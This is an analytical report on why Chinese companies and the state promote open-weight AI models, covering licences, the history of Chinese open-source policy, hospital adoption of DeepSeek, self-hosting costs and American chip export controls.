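# Why China releases open-weight AI models, and how it weighs the risks

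## What are open-weight models, and where do China's stand?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone may download, run on their own machines and alter. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, publish most of the strongest ones. Leading American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep their best models on servers they control and sell access to them. The Chinese government encourages open release, but it also wants AI to stay secure and controllable, which is harder to ensure once outsiders have copies of a model. Releases continued despite this concern, but three developments in late 2026 made it less clear that they will keep doing so: an export-control proposal in October, Alibaba's decision to keep its Qwen4-Max closed, and a new release policy from DeepSeek in December.

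### From training to a download

Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on 2.8 trillion numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, the developer's computers work through an enormous body of text, compare each prediction with the words that actually followed, and adjust the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. A second phase, post-training, adjusts the weights further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. The finished weights are stored in a set of files. Anyone who has them can run the model with a standard program, without the training data or the original computers.

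When Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, it did not release the weights. According to Willison (2026), a programmer's running log of new models, K3 was available through the company's website and its API (which lets other software send requests to the model), and the weights were promised by 27 July. For those eleven days K3 was in practice a closed model. Moonshot's servers handled every request, which gives a developer a good deal of control. It can block dangerous requests before they reach the model and dangerous answers before they reach the user. It can also monitor who is asking for what and close the account of someone who seems to be writing malware. If the model turns out to have a flaw, the developer can replace it with a corrected version overnight, without the user having to do anything, or shut it down.

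DeepSeek has used the last two of these powers on its own service. In January 2025, developers reached its R1 model by putting the name "deepseek-reasoner" in their requests. By April 2026, the same name led to a newer model, and DeepSeek (2026) announced that the name would stop working on 24 July. Anyone who downloaded R1's weights can still run the original model.

Moonshot gave up the same powers over K3 on 27 July, when it put the weights on Hugging Face, the American site where most developers publish their models. *Kimi's Tightrope*, written for Interconnected that day, noted that people with enough computing power could now run K3 without interacting with its maker. Their requests no longer pass through Moonshot, so the company cannot filter or monitor them. Moonshot can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and deleting the files from Hugging Face would not remove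 the copies people already have.

After a model's weights are released, some control remains with whoever runs it. A bank that runs K3 in its own data centre, or a cloud company that rents it out, can add its own filters and monitoring, but a criminal group will not. For now, size also limits who can run the model. K3's files come to 1.56 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Most people who use such a model therefore rent it from a company that hosts it.

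A downloaded model keeps whatever training has put into its weights, including any tendency to refuse harmful requests. But people who have the weights can train them further, in whatever direction they like. This fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is K3 with much more post-training, and Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base as GLM-5.2. Outsiders usually work on a smaller scale, but removing a model's refusals is a fairly small change.

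A developer that wants to limit misuse has to take most of its precautions before it publishes the weights. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The reduction was modest, and the released version still scored far above K3, which solved 33.3%. A developer can also hold back part of the product. The downloadable version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 handles only text, while the hosted version also accepts images and has built-in tools, according to the model card that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published with the weights.

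### Open source and the licences

Open-weight models are not strictly open source, though people often call them that. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, follows the usual distinction that anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while an open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that others can study or rebuild it. Few developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the formal open-source definition requires. The term is used more loosely in China, where DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as "fully open-source" on the basis of its weights, code and a technical report, and official documents also apply the term to open-weight models.

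The licence determines what people may lawfully do with the files. The MIT licence, one of the most permissive, gives anyone free permission to use, copy, change, redistribute and sell the work, provided that copies keep the copyright notice. It also disclaims any warranty or liability. Apache 2.0, the other common permissive licence, adds a grant of patent rights. Chinese developers moved towards these terms in 2025. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study of the Chinese developers, contrasts DeepSeek's V3 of December 2024, whose licence limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, with R1, released a month later under the plain MIT licence. DeepSeek also allowed users to train other models on R1's outputs.

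In 2026 the licences of the largest models began to diverge. DeepSeek and Z.ai stayed with MIT. Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for K3, which keeps most of the MIT permissions but requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to the model and has group revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Very large consumer products must also display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt. Alibaba set similar terms for its biggest Qwen3.8 model, with a $50 million threshold, but released the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, as eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reported.

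These conditions are meant to bring in money. K3's licence restricts what people do with the model only by requiring them to obey applicable law, and a licence does little to stop someone who already intends to break it.

### How Chinese models got here

The first widely used open-weight language models were American. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* calls the largest Llama 2 the first open model to approach the frontier, the highest capability anyone had reached at the time. Chinese developers were then scrambling to respond to the United States' October 2022 restrictions on exporting the most powerful AI chips to China, and to OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT a month later. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that many Chinese labs began by building on Llama and its architecture.

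The dependence did not last long. DeepSeek published its V2 model in May 2024, V3 in December and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in written steps before answering. DeepSeek said it performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. The release alarmed investors, causing the chip maker Nvidia to suffer the largest one-day loss of market value in American stock-market history. DeepSeek also used R1 to train a set of smaller models, some built on Llama and others on Alibaba's Qwen.

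Other companies followed, including some that had started out closed. Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed and, according to Interconnected, switched because hardly anyone used it. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models until the company released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. By December of that year, Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 open models from five Chinese labs that ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers and vote. They warn that the site's rankings can be gamed, but a lead that broad is hard to explain by gaming alone.

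Most of the main 2026 models are much larger than R1, though GLM-5.2 is only slightly so.

| Model | Developer | Weights public | Total weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion | MIT |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | MIT |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | 753 billion | MIT |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own |
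| Qwen3.8 (largest version) | Alibaba | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | Alibaba's own |

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 4 November. DeepSeek published V4's weights on the day it announced the model, but the other developers offered their models through a hosted service first. The weights came three days later for GLM-5.2, eleven for K3 and twelve for K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba promised the Qwen3.8 weights for the week after launch. During the delay, the developer is the only seller and has a last chance to find problems while it can still withdraw the model.

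### The companies and the agencies

The companies differ a good deal in size and in what else they have to sell:

- DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which also funded it.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce group, is China's leading cloud provider and makes the Qwen models. It has also kept some of its flagships closed.
- Moonshot AI, a startup founded in 2023 with money from Alibaba and Tencent among others, makes Kimi.
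- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University, has both technology companies and state entities among its investors, and makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax is another of the startups, and released its open-weight M1 in June 2025.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao assistant and has also released open models.
- Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and makes Ernie.

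On the government side, several bodies have a say, and none of them owns the question of open weights outright:

- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and AI services offered to the public.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research policy and the ethics rules for research.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the software and telecommunications industries and much of the work on technical standards.
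- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, coordinates the drive to bring AI into the wider economy.

### How far behind the best closed models

On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, used scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. He chose that index over the company's better-known Intelligence Index because the latter changes its tests between versions, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. K3.1 Pro scored 337, so he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least 337. That model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By December the closed leader was Claude Fable 5.2, at 368.

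How far Chinese open-weight models lag behind the closed frontier depends on the date used. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. The lag was 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot first offered the model on its own service. R1 was 130 days behind at release, and K3 was 95. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it appeared on 1 December, so American open models trail Chinese ones by about as much as Chinese ones trail the closed frontier.

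Other estimates from 2026 are somewhat longer. In September Mozilla cited an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and its own analysis of the length of tasks models can complete gave 4.4 months. In August Webster said the consensus in Silicon Valley was roughly six months. All of these estimates predate K3.1 Pro, which may explain part of the difference. The gap also depends on the test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives coding agents realistic jobs, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% for the model, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But a joint American and British government analysis that Webster cites placed the top Chinese models well behind the American ones in offensive hacking.

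As of late 2026, China's open-weight models are probably roughly three to four months behind the closed models already on sale. American labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer.

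## Why did the Chinese state promote open-source software before large language models?

Long before companies began releasing language models, Chinese officials supported open-source software, at first mainly to help the country catch up. Chinese companies could build on code that programmers elsewhere had already written and tested, and could share the cost of improving it. After the United States cut Huawei, the telecoms and phone maker, off from much American technology in 2019, open source also offered protection, because a foreign supplier cannot easily take back code it has published. Most of the state's effort went into operating systems, code hosting and chips. This work helped create the conditions for open-weight AI, but private labs made the early decisions to release their models.

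### The 2017 AI plan

In 2012, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) created the China Open Source Cloud League to develop open-source cloud computing. According to the European Commission, the league later worked with Peking University on the Mulan licence, a Chinese open-source licence.

Open source was part of national AI policy by July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and "Open-Source and Open" was one of its four basic principles. The principle covered more than publishing code. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), it also includes companies, universities and research institutes innovating together and sharing the results, the exchange of technology between military and civilian users, and taking part in AI research and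 governance around the world.

The State Council called for shared open-source platforms for AI software and hardware, including common frameworks for deep learning. A framework is a library of code that handles the routine mathematics of building and training a model, so that each research group does not have to write its own. In the same document, the State Council acknowledged that China needed this help because it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and software, and because its companies and institutes did not yet have much international influence. Meinhardt and colleagues read the open-source principle as a way to combine the country's scattered strengths.

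The drafters cannot have been thinking of large language models. Webster points out that the Google paper that led to these models had only just appeared, and that the phrase then suggested sharing technical advances across sectors. By the time Xi Jinping used the phrase in July 2026, it also referred to open weights.

### What changed with Huawei

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant companies needed a licence to supply it with American technology. Google had supplied its app store, Maps and Gmail to Huawei under contract, and could no longer provide them for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use the core of Android, Google's phone operating system, because Google had published it as open source.

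Open code is hard to withdraw because its licence gives everyone permission in advance. A copy on a Chinese server keeps working whatever happens to trade relations, and American export rules largely exempt software that anyone can freely download. The protection is incomplete in two ways that shaped what China built next. Improvements may still come from abroad, and an American company may own the website that hosts the code.

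Chinese writing on open source soon reflected the new concern. In *国际开源发展经验及其对我国开源创新体系建设的启示*, a 2021 paper on the lessons of foreign open-source projects, Long, Wang and colleagues called an open-source innovation system an important route to technological self-reliance. Its authors included researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body. The older aim of catching up remained, and open source served both aims, because a company that builds on open code gets a working product sooner and depends less on a foreign seller.

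### A foundation and two operating systems

Preparations for China's first open-source foundation, OpenAtom, began in June 2019, the month after the Huawei restrictions. According to 河套网's *Shenzhen OpenAtom Open Source Technology Service Center* (2021), a page on a Shenzhen government site, MIIT worked on it with Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the server maker Inspur. The ministry approved the proposal in December, and the foundation registered in June 2020. The foundation may have been a response to the restrictions, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

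If Huawei owns the code and name of an operating system, a rival that builds on it depends on Huawei's goodwill. The OpenAtom Foundation instead holds a project's intellectual property so that no outside party can disrupt the project, and companies contribute under common rules. The phone makers Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, all competitors of Huawei, were among its first ten council members. A technical committee decides which projects to accept and when they are mature enough to "graduate", while the staff help with legal work, funding and publicity. The foundation now has more than 50 projects that are in incubation or have graduated.

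OpenAtom is formally a non-profit, but it has close ties to the state, and the government's role in it is hard to separate from that of the tech companies involved. According to the OpenAtom Foundation's *About Us* page, its chairman, Xie Shaofeng, is a former chief engineer of MIIT and once ran its software department. The foundation's secretary-general was deputy director of the ministry's general office. The four deputy chairs come from Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Inspur.

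Two of its main projects came from Huawei. OpenHarmony is an operating system for phones, household appliances and other connected devices. Huawei began working on it in 2012 and stepped up the work in 2019 to rely less on Android, according to a 2021 survey of Chinese open-source projects by Interconnected. Huawei's HarmonyOS is a commercial version built on OpenHarmony, according to the Eclipse Foundation, a European partner of OpenAtom. Other companies can build their own versions. Wang Chenglu, who led the development of HarmonyOS at Huawei, now runs a separate company that has contributed more than 2.8 million lines of code to OpenHarmony.

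openEuler does a similar job for servers. It grew out of EulerOS, which Huawei had developed as a common system for many of its own products. Like most server systems it uses Linux, whose core an international community of programmers maintains. The openEuler community adds other software, tests that everything works together and distributes updates. A Chinese bank can therefore run its servers without buying from an American vendor, but openEuler still draws on improvements to Linux made around the world.

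### A home for the code, and a free design for chips

Programmers also need a code host, which stores a project with a record of every change and lets strangers propose corrections and combine their work. The largest, Microsoft's GitHub, had more than 40 million users in 2019, according to Sixth Tone. Chinese developers relied on it heavily. The South China Morning Post reported in August 2020 that China wanted a "plan B" as Huawei lost access to American technology.

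The Shenzhen company Open Source China started Gitee, a code hosting platform, in 2013. In July 2020 MIIT chose it for a project to build an "independent, open source hosting platform". By then, more than 5 million developers and 100,000 companies used Gitee, according to CnTechPost's *China builds code hosting platform with Gitee to replace GitHub* (2020). The government, several universities and companies including Huawei backed the service.

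A domestic host can keep Chinese projects online if an American one shuts them out, but replacing the foreign programmers who use GitHub is much harder. OpenHarmony kept its main code on Gitee, and Interconnected predicted that this would hold the project back because Gitee had little appeal to developers outside China.

RISC-V extends the idea to hardware. It is an instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor understands. Software has to use those commands to run, so whoever controls a popular instruction set has much power over the chips that support it. Arm, a British company, charges chip makers to use its instruction set, while anyone may use RISC-V without paying or asking permission. In October 2021 Alibaba published some of its own RISC-V processor designs under the name OpenXuantie. Interconnected picked the project as a dark horse, partly because India, Japan, South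 Korea and other countries also had reasons to want chips that no single company controlled.

RISC-V offers less protection than open software. Anyone can copy a program at almost no cost, but a chip maker using RISC-V still needs design software, manufacturing equipment and a factory. MIIT listed chip-design software among China's weak points in 2021, and the American controls introduced in 2022 cover advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

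### Open source in the 2021 plans

By 2021 the government had made support for open-source software part of its general economic planning. The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, treats technological self-reliance as support for the country's overall development. In the plan, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the government promises to support open-source communities and improve the law on open-source intellectual property. It also encourages companies to open their source code, hardware designs and services. The plan's AI programme included open-source platforms such as deep-learning frameworks, much as in 2017.

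MIIT filled in the details that November in its plan for the software industry, *“十四五”软件和信息技术服务业发展规划*. Officials argued that the rest of the world already depended on open source. They said 99% of companies used it and described it as the industry's "library of standard parts". They also made a security argument, ranking a fragile supply chain first among the industry's problems and warning that it could break. MERICS's *Software industry + Labor gap + Big data*, an analysis from a German institute that studies China, accordingly presented the plan as an attempt to reduce reliance on foreign technology.

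The ministry wanted two or three open-source communities with international influence by 2025, and more than ten high-quality projects. To achieve this, it promised to develop foundations and code-hosting platforms, and to support leading companies that started projects in fields from operating systems to AI. It also wanted open-source licences that complied with Chinese law. When Xie Shaofeng, now OpenAtom's chairman, presented the plan in China Electronics News (2021), he cited Xi's instruction to concentrate on breakthroughs in key software.

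The ministry wanted Chinese projects to attract developers from around the world, which was difficult to reconcile with its aim of making software "secure and controllable". The plan includes reviews of software for data security and "content security", which in China usually concerns material the authorities consider harmful or politically unacceptable. Foreign programmers had little reason to join a project if officials might decide what could appear in it.

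### Gitee locks its public code

In May 2022 users of Gitee found that the site had hidden public code. Developers had been able to publish projects immediately, but Gitee announced that its staff would now review every new project by hand before it went public. It would also make existing public projects private until they had been reviewed. The South China Morning Post quoted the company as saying the change was "forced out of necessity", but Gitee did not say what had forced it.

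Many people assumed that the government had ordered the review, according to Open Source For You's *How Censoring Open Source Coders In China Could Backfire*, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The article adds that Gitee did not answer when the magazine asked for an explanation. No order has come to light, but the guess is still reasonable, because censorship was tightening at the time and a company has little commercial reason to hide its customers' work. Developers worried that the review would discourage people from contributing.

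The review harmed developers beyond the short delay, because open-source projects borrow from one another, and a programmer who cannot see another team's code cannot check it, correct it or build on it. The case also showed a drawback of moving code from GitHub to Gitee. The move made it harder for Washington to cut Chinese developers off, but it also gave Chinese regulators more control over the code.

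### From software to AI models

There is some continuity between this policy and the later wave of open-weight models. By the time DeepSeek released R1, officials had been praising open source for years, so a company that published a model could present it as a contribution to a national goal. Meinhardt and colleagues also point to the state's investment in engineering education, AI research and computing infrastructure, and conclude that its support played a substantial part in the success of open models.

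But none of the main plans asked companies to publish the weights of their best models. The State Council's 2017 plan largely left the choice of technical path to companies. Close observers did not foresee open-weight language models either. When Interconnected named the six projects most likely to meet MIIT's target for international influence by 2025, the list included OpenHarmony, OpenXuantie, Baidu's self-driving software Apollo and two databases, but no language model.

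DeepSeek, the lab that did most to change foreign opinion of Chinese AI, seems to have had little or no direct state support. Meinhardt and colleagues found that it gained major political recognition only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention, when Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium. They say the state has supported open models mostly by creating favourable conditions, although some local governments have since begun to offer money and other help to AI projects that work with open-source communities.

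Baidu is perhaps the best evidence that favourable conditions were not enough to make companies open their language models. It had helped to found OpenAtom, had been publishing Apollo's code since 2017, and knew that the government wanted more open source. Yet it kept its Ernie language models closed until five months after R1 had shown how much attention an open model could attract.

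## How do open weights fit China's plan to spread AI through its economy?

The Chinese government wants AI to reach most of the economy by 2030. Free, downloadable models help because an organisation can start using one without paying its maker or sending data to anyone else. Within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1, many leading hospitals announced that they had adopted it. But running a free model still takes expensive hardware, and ByteDance's Doubao models have reached an enormous number of people without being open. Open weights probably matter most to organisations that have to keep their data on site, while cheap access seems to matter more to most other users.

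### From a free download to wider use

Before 2025, a hospital that wanted a language model to help write patient records had few good options. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, by Jiang, Wang and colleagues, attributes hospitals' limited use of such models to restrictive licences, infrastructure demands and high costs. DeepSeek's R1 removed the licensing problem and was free to download, but hospitals still had to pay for computers and for people to run them.

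A hospital that runs a model on its own servers can use it without patient records leaving the building. Chang, Xu and Wei (2025), who work in the neurosurgery department of a leading Beijing hospital, write in *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap* that privacy and cost are two of the main obstacles to using language models in clinics, and that DeepSeek eases both. Government offices, banks and the armed forces have similar reasons to want the weights. Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that such users can run an open model entirely offline and fine-tune it on classified data. A closed Chinese service would also keep the data in China, but its provider could cut off the customer's access.

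An open model can also have many sellers. A cloud company, a server maker and a hospital-software firm can all offer R1, and a customer unhappy with one can switch to another and keep the same model. This competition should push the price down towards the cost of running the model.

Some of these sellers will adapt the model for uses that its maker would never bother with. The First Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University and a company called Digital Health China used DeepSeek in a system for peritoneal dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure, according to Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*. DeepSeek would have little reason to build such a specialised product itself. (The study's authors include someone from Digital Health China, so its praise for the system deserves some caution.)

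A lab that gives its model away earns nothing from these uses, a problem that has divided Chinese technology executives.

### What the plans ask for

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), often called the AI Plus opinions, instructs ministries and provincial governments to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation. It sets targets for the "penetration" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The goal is for China to have fully become an "intelligent economy" by 2035.

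The paragraph that sets these targets doesn't explain how officials will measure penetration. Elsewhere the document lists AI phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables as smart devices. Someone who buys a phone whose assistant runs on a closed model would presumably count toward the targets, so China could meet them without any open-weight models.

Open source is one of the plan's supporting measures. The State Council wants developers to pool and open up models, tools and datasets, and promises better ways to assess and reward their contributions. It encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work and to count it in staff evaluations. It also supports companies and research institutes in finding efficient new ways to use open source. None of this requires a company to publish its weights. The State Council backs hosted services as well as downloads,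 since the preceding measure promotes "Model as a Service", in which a provider runs the model for its customers.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, is less specific about adoption. The legislature passed it on 12 March 2026, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). None of the plan's 20 main indicators measures the use of AI, according to the translation by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform (*Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*). The closest is the core digital industries' share of GDP, which the government expects to grow from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030.

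In the plan, the government promises to continue the AI Plus programme, but the chapter on bringing AI into the economy mentions open source only briefly. The government promises to strengthen the open-source ecosystem and the arrangements that support it and, under international cooperation, to develop open-source technology and communities with a global reach more quickly. The plan covers computing power in more detail. The government intends to expand cloud services and cut computing costs for small and medium-sized companies, which would help because computing is the main expense when the model is free.

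MIIT has also drawn up AI programmes for particular industries. In January 2026, two months before the Five-Year Plan passed, MIIT and other agencies published *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (2026). In CSET's translation, it calls for selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" and building a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem. A plan for the software industry followed later that year. The ministry wants suppliers to offer smaller companies simple, low-cost AI products, according to *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026) in 人民日报, the Communist Party's main newspaper.

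### Hospitals adopt R1

The first of China's top 100 hospitals to announce that it was using DeepSeek did so on 10 February 2025, three weeks after R1 came out and six months before the State Council published its AI Plus document. Jiang and colleagues searched the hospitals' websites and WeChat accounts and found 37 deployments within a month of the first, and 58 in 48 hospitals by late June. Earlier policy may have helped. Lv and colleagues note that in 2024 the health authorities published a guide to 84 possible uses of AI in health care.

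In 37 of the 58 cases the hospital said it ran the model privately, and in the other 21 it didn't say. The most common purpose was to help with diagnosis, which 60% of the announcements mentioned. Half mentioned clinical paperwork, and 48% mentioned appointments.

Less prestigious hospitals adopted R1 too, often in a smaller form. Lv and colleagues looked at ten early adopters outside the top 20, all of which ran the model on site. Two used only the full 671-billion-weight R1. The other eight used smaller models that DeepSeek had trained with R1's help, with 70 billion or 32 billion weights. Beihai People's Hospital, for example, used the 32-billion version to improve its documents and management. The smaller models are less capable, but hospitals can choose one they can afford. Because the researchers picked hospitals that had already adopted DeepSeek, their sample can't show how common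 adoption was.

These are all counts of announcements, and there is much less evidence about what happened afterwards. Only 21 of the 58 announcements clearly stated that the hospital had assessed the model before using it. Thirteen gave results, and none explained the assessment in detail. Jiang and colleagues also found 27 studies of DeepSeek's performance on clinical cases, but none tested a system that one of these hospitals had deployed.

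*DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a comment in a medical journal, credits DeepSeek with a 40-fold increase in the efficiency of patient follow-up. A gain of that size is plausible if software sends messages that nurses used to send by hand, but it wouldn't show that patients were healthier.

Hospitals and companies also had reasons to announce early. Caixin Global (2025) reported in March that the rush to adopt DeepSeek had lifted the share prices of Chinese health companies. At the time, China's basic health insurance covered no medical AI products, so hospitals that wanted to use one widely would probably have had to pay for it themselves.

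The use of open models is much better documented in hospitals than in city governments or factories. For government offices, the Five-Year Plan calls for introducing large language models in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner", which is more cautious than its language on industry. MIIT has a target of 1,000 benchmark factories, but even meeting it would not show how many of them use an open model or how much they use it.

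### When does hosting become cheaper?

A hosted service typically charges for each token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. An organisation that runs its own model pays roughly the same each year however much it uses the model. Running its own model is therefore cheaper if the number of tokens it uses in a year exceeds the yearly cost of running the model divided by the hosted service's price per token.

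Lv and colleagues estimate that the 32-billion-parameter model costs a hospital 100,000 to 300,000 yuan a year, and the full R1 at least 2 million. The estimate for the full model is probably low, because the hardware they list for it has 160 gigabytes of graphics memory, and R1's weights take up about 335 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight.

Tencent's office assistant WorkBuddy gives a rough idea of the price of a hosted service. Its users process more than 100 trillion tokens a day, and it earns revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, according to 东方财富网's *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据 AI办公进入实战期* (2026). That comes to about 1.4 US cents per million tokens, or 0.1 yuan at about 7 yuan to the dollar. This is Tencent's average revenue, and a business using a model through an API could pay far more. The average probably includes many people who pay nothing and files that the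 assistant rereads many times at little cost. The table therefore adds two higher, hypothetical prices. It assumes 200,000 yuan a year for the smaller model, the middle of the range, and 2 million for the full R1.

| Price per million tokens | Break-even for the 32-billion model | Break-even for the full R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 yuan (WorkBuddy's average revenue) | 5.5 billion tokens a day | 55 billion tokens a day |
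| 1 yuan (hypothetical) | 550 million tokens a day | 5.5 billion tokens a day |
| 10 yuan (hypothetical) | 55 million tokens a day | 550 million tokens a day |

If each request and its answer come to 5,000 tokens, the smaller model pays for itself at about 11,000 requests a day when hosted models charge 10 yuan per million tokens. A large hospital with thousands of staff might reach that, but a county hospital probably wouldn't. At 0.1 yuan, self-hosting never pays for itself, because the model would have to process about 63,000 tokens a second, day and night. The single gaming graphics card in the set-up that Lv and colleagues describe could manage a few thousand at best. The comparison also favours self-hosting, because it doesn't account for the 32-billion-parameter model being much weaker than the best models that providers host.

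So saving money is unlikely to be the main reason so many hospitals run DeepSeek themselves. Lv and colleagues attribute the choice partly to policy requirements and partly to the difficulty of removing identifying details from patient records before sending them elsewhere. They suggest small institutions could rent a model in the cloud, which avoids the initial expense, although the bills may eventually exceed the cost of hosting. With an open model, the customer can at least choose which company to rent from.

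### Doubao and the case for cheap access

ByteDance, which keeps its Doubao models closed, is the best counterexample to the diffusion argument. The Doubao app had passed 200 million daily users by September 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). Businesses are paying for closed services too. ByteDance launched an office assistant, Doubao Work, on 25 August. Within three months it had 8 million daily users and 2 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue from business customers, according to company figures reported in *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (李, 2026).

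None of these users had to download a model or buy a server, and most people don't want to. A closed app that works immediately is more useful to an office worwho wants a long document summarized than free model weights that a specialist has to run. If the aim is to get AI onto most phones and into most offices, low prices and convenient products probably matter more than open weights.

Open models may still help keep those prices low, since a closed provider that charges too much risks losing customers to companies that host free ones. But competition among closed services could also keep prices low, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

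Doubao Work also shows that open and closed models can spread together. On 12 November ByteDance added Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to the product, alongside two of its own models. Customers can choose among them, and each model uses up their allowance at a different rate, according to 吕 (2026), *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*. Public weights let ByteDance run its rivals' models on its own servers, though it may instead pay the developers for access. Either way, some people now use Moonshot's or DeepSeek's models through an app from ByteDance, which keeps its own best models closed.

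National figures don't separate open models from closed ones. China used about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and 140 trillion in March 2026, according to data presented at a press conference of the World Internet Conference. 人民日报 puts the June figure at more than 500 trillion. Such a large increase in three months suggests the March and June figures may measure different things.

Token counts are also a poor guide to how many people use AI. WorkBuddy had over 10 million daily users in early November, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026), so each user accounted for about 10 million tokens a day, far more than anyone could read. Most of those tokens probably come from the assistant working through files and checking its own steps. If people who already use AI hand more of their work to agents, the national total can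 multiply without AI spreading to new workplaces.

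## How do open weights help China under American chip controls?

Running AI takes many chips, and American export controls limit which ones Chinese companies can buy. Open weights ease the shortage because other companies can run a lab's model on their own hardware, labs can reuse one another's methods, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to models that many customers want. Published weights are also hard for Washington to restrict. But open weights only help China get more out of the chips it already has. In mid-2026, its labs still trained their strongest models largely on American-designed chips in other countries.

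### The controls so far

Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the main supplier, designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and a year later the Biden administration restricted those too. The Trump administration then loosened the rules for some chips. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

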